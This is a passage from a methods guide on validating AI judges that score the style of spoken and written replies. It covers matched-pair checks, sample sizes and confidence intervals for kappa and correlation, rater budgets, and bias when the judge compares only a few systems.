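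That is good evidence that a judge can detect a change of register, but register is one part of style, and a reply can suit a first-year student and still be full of brackets. The conciseness score in EVA-Bench, on which judges and linguists agreed closely, covers another part.

Delivery has had more attention, but the results are less reassuring. Human agreement on StyleSet's role-play task was low. *Human or Machine?* used 2,968 human judgments of spoken dialogues and found that general AI models could not reliably tell people from machines.

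A team that relies on a style score will therefore have to do its own validation. Matched pairs make this easier. The team can write two versions of 30 answers, one meant to be read and one meant to be heard, with the same facts in both, and have people listen to each pair. If the raters can't agree on which version is easier to follow, the scale needs revision. If they do agree, the judge should give higher style scores to the versions they chose and similar content scores to both versions.

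### How many responses are enough?

The uncertainty in kappa depends mainly on the number of responses. If p is the observed share of matches and c is the share expected by chance, the standard error is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n) / (1 − c)

*MSI-Bench* provides realistic values for the formula. Its judge and human raters agreed on 82.6% of yes/no decisions, with a kappa of 0.63, which implies chance agreement of c = 0.53. The published 95% interval for kappa, based on 869 human labels, is 0.57 to 0.69. The table shows the intervals the formula gives for smaller samples, along with the intervals for a correlation of 0.60.

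| Responses | Interval for a kappa of 0.63 | Interval for a correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 400 | 0.55 to 0.71 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

Thirty responses, the number used in several of the studies above, are too few to distinguish a poor judge from an excellent one. About 100 are enough to reject a bad judge, and 200 give an estimate precise enough for most decisions. Going from 200 to 400 doubles the work but narrows the confidence interval by less than a third.

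Having three raters score 200 responses on three scales takes 1,800 ratings. At a minute each, that is 30 hours of listening, or about 40 if a quarter of the ratings are unusable. Ten raters scoring 60 responses would take the same number of ratings and give more dependable human scores, but the interval for the correlation would be wide, from 0.41 to 0.74. Three raters on 200 responses is usually the better choice.

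Repeated votes on one question add less than they seem to. If five people vote on each of 20 questions, and votes on the same question correlate at 0.4, the 100 votes carry about as much information as

100 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 38

independent ones. The margin of error for a win rate near 50% is then 16 percentage points, not 10. To get honest intervals for any of these measures, including weighted kappa, a team can draw whole questions at random with replacement, recalculate the measure, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

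Scoring more responses doesn't make a rank correlation more convincing if there are only a few systems. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 ranked four models in the same order as people did, but a random ranking would do that one time in 24. A team with two to four systems should instead compare the gap between systems in the judge's scores with the gap in people's scores. If people score the new version of an assistant 0.05 points above the old one on average across 200 shared questions, and the judge scores it 0.40 above, the judge is biased towards the new version, even if its scores correlate well with people's.
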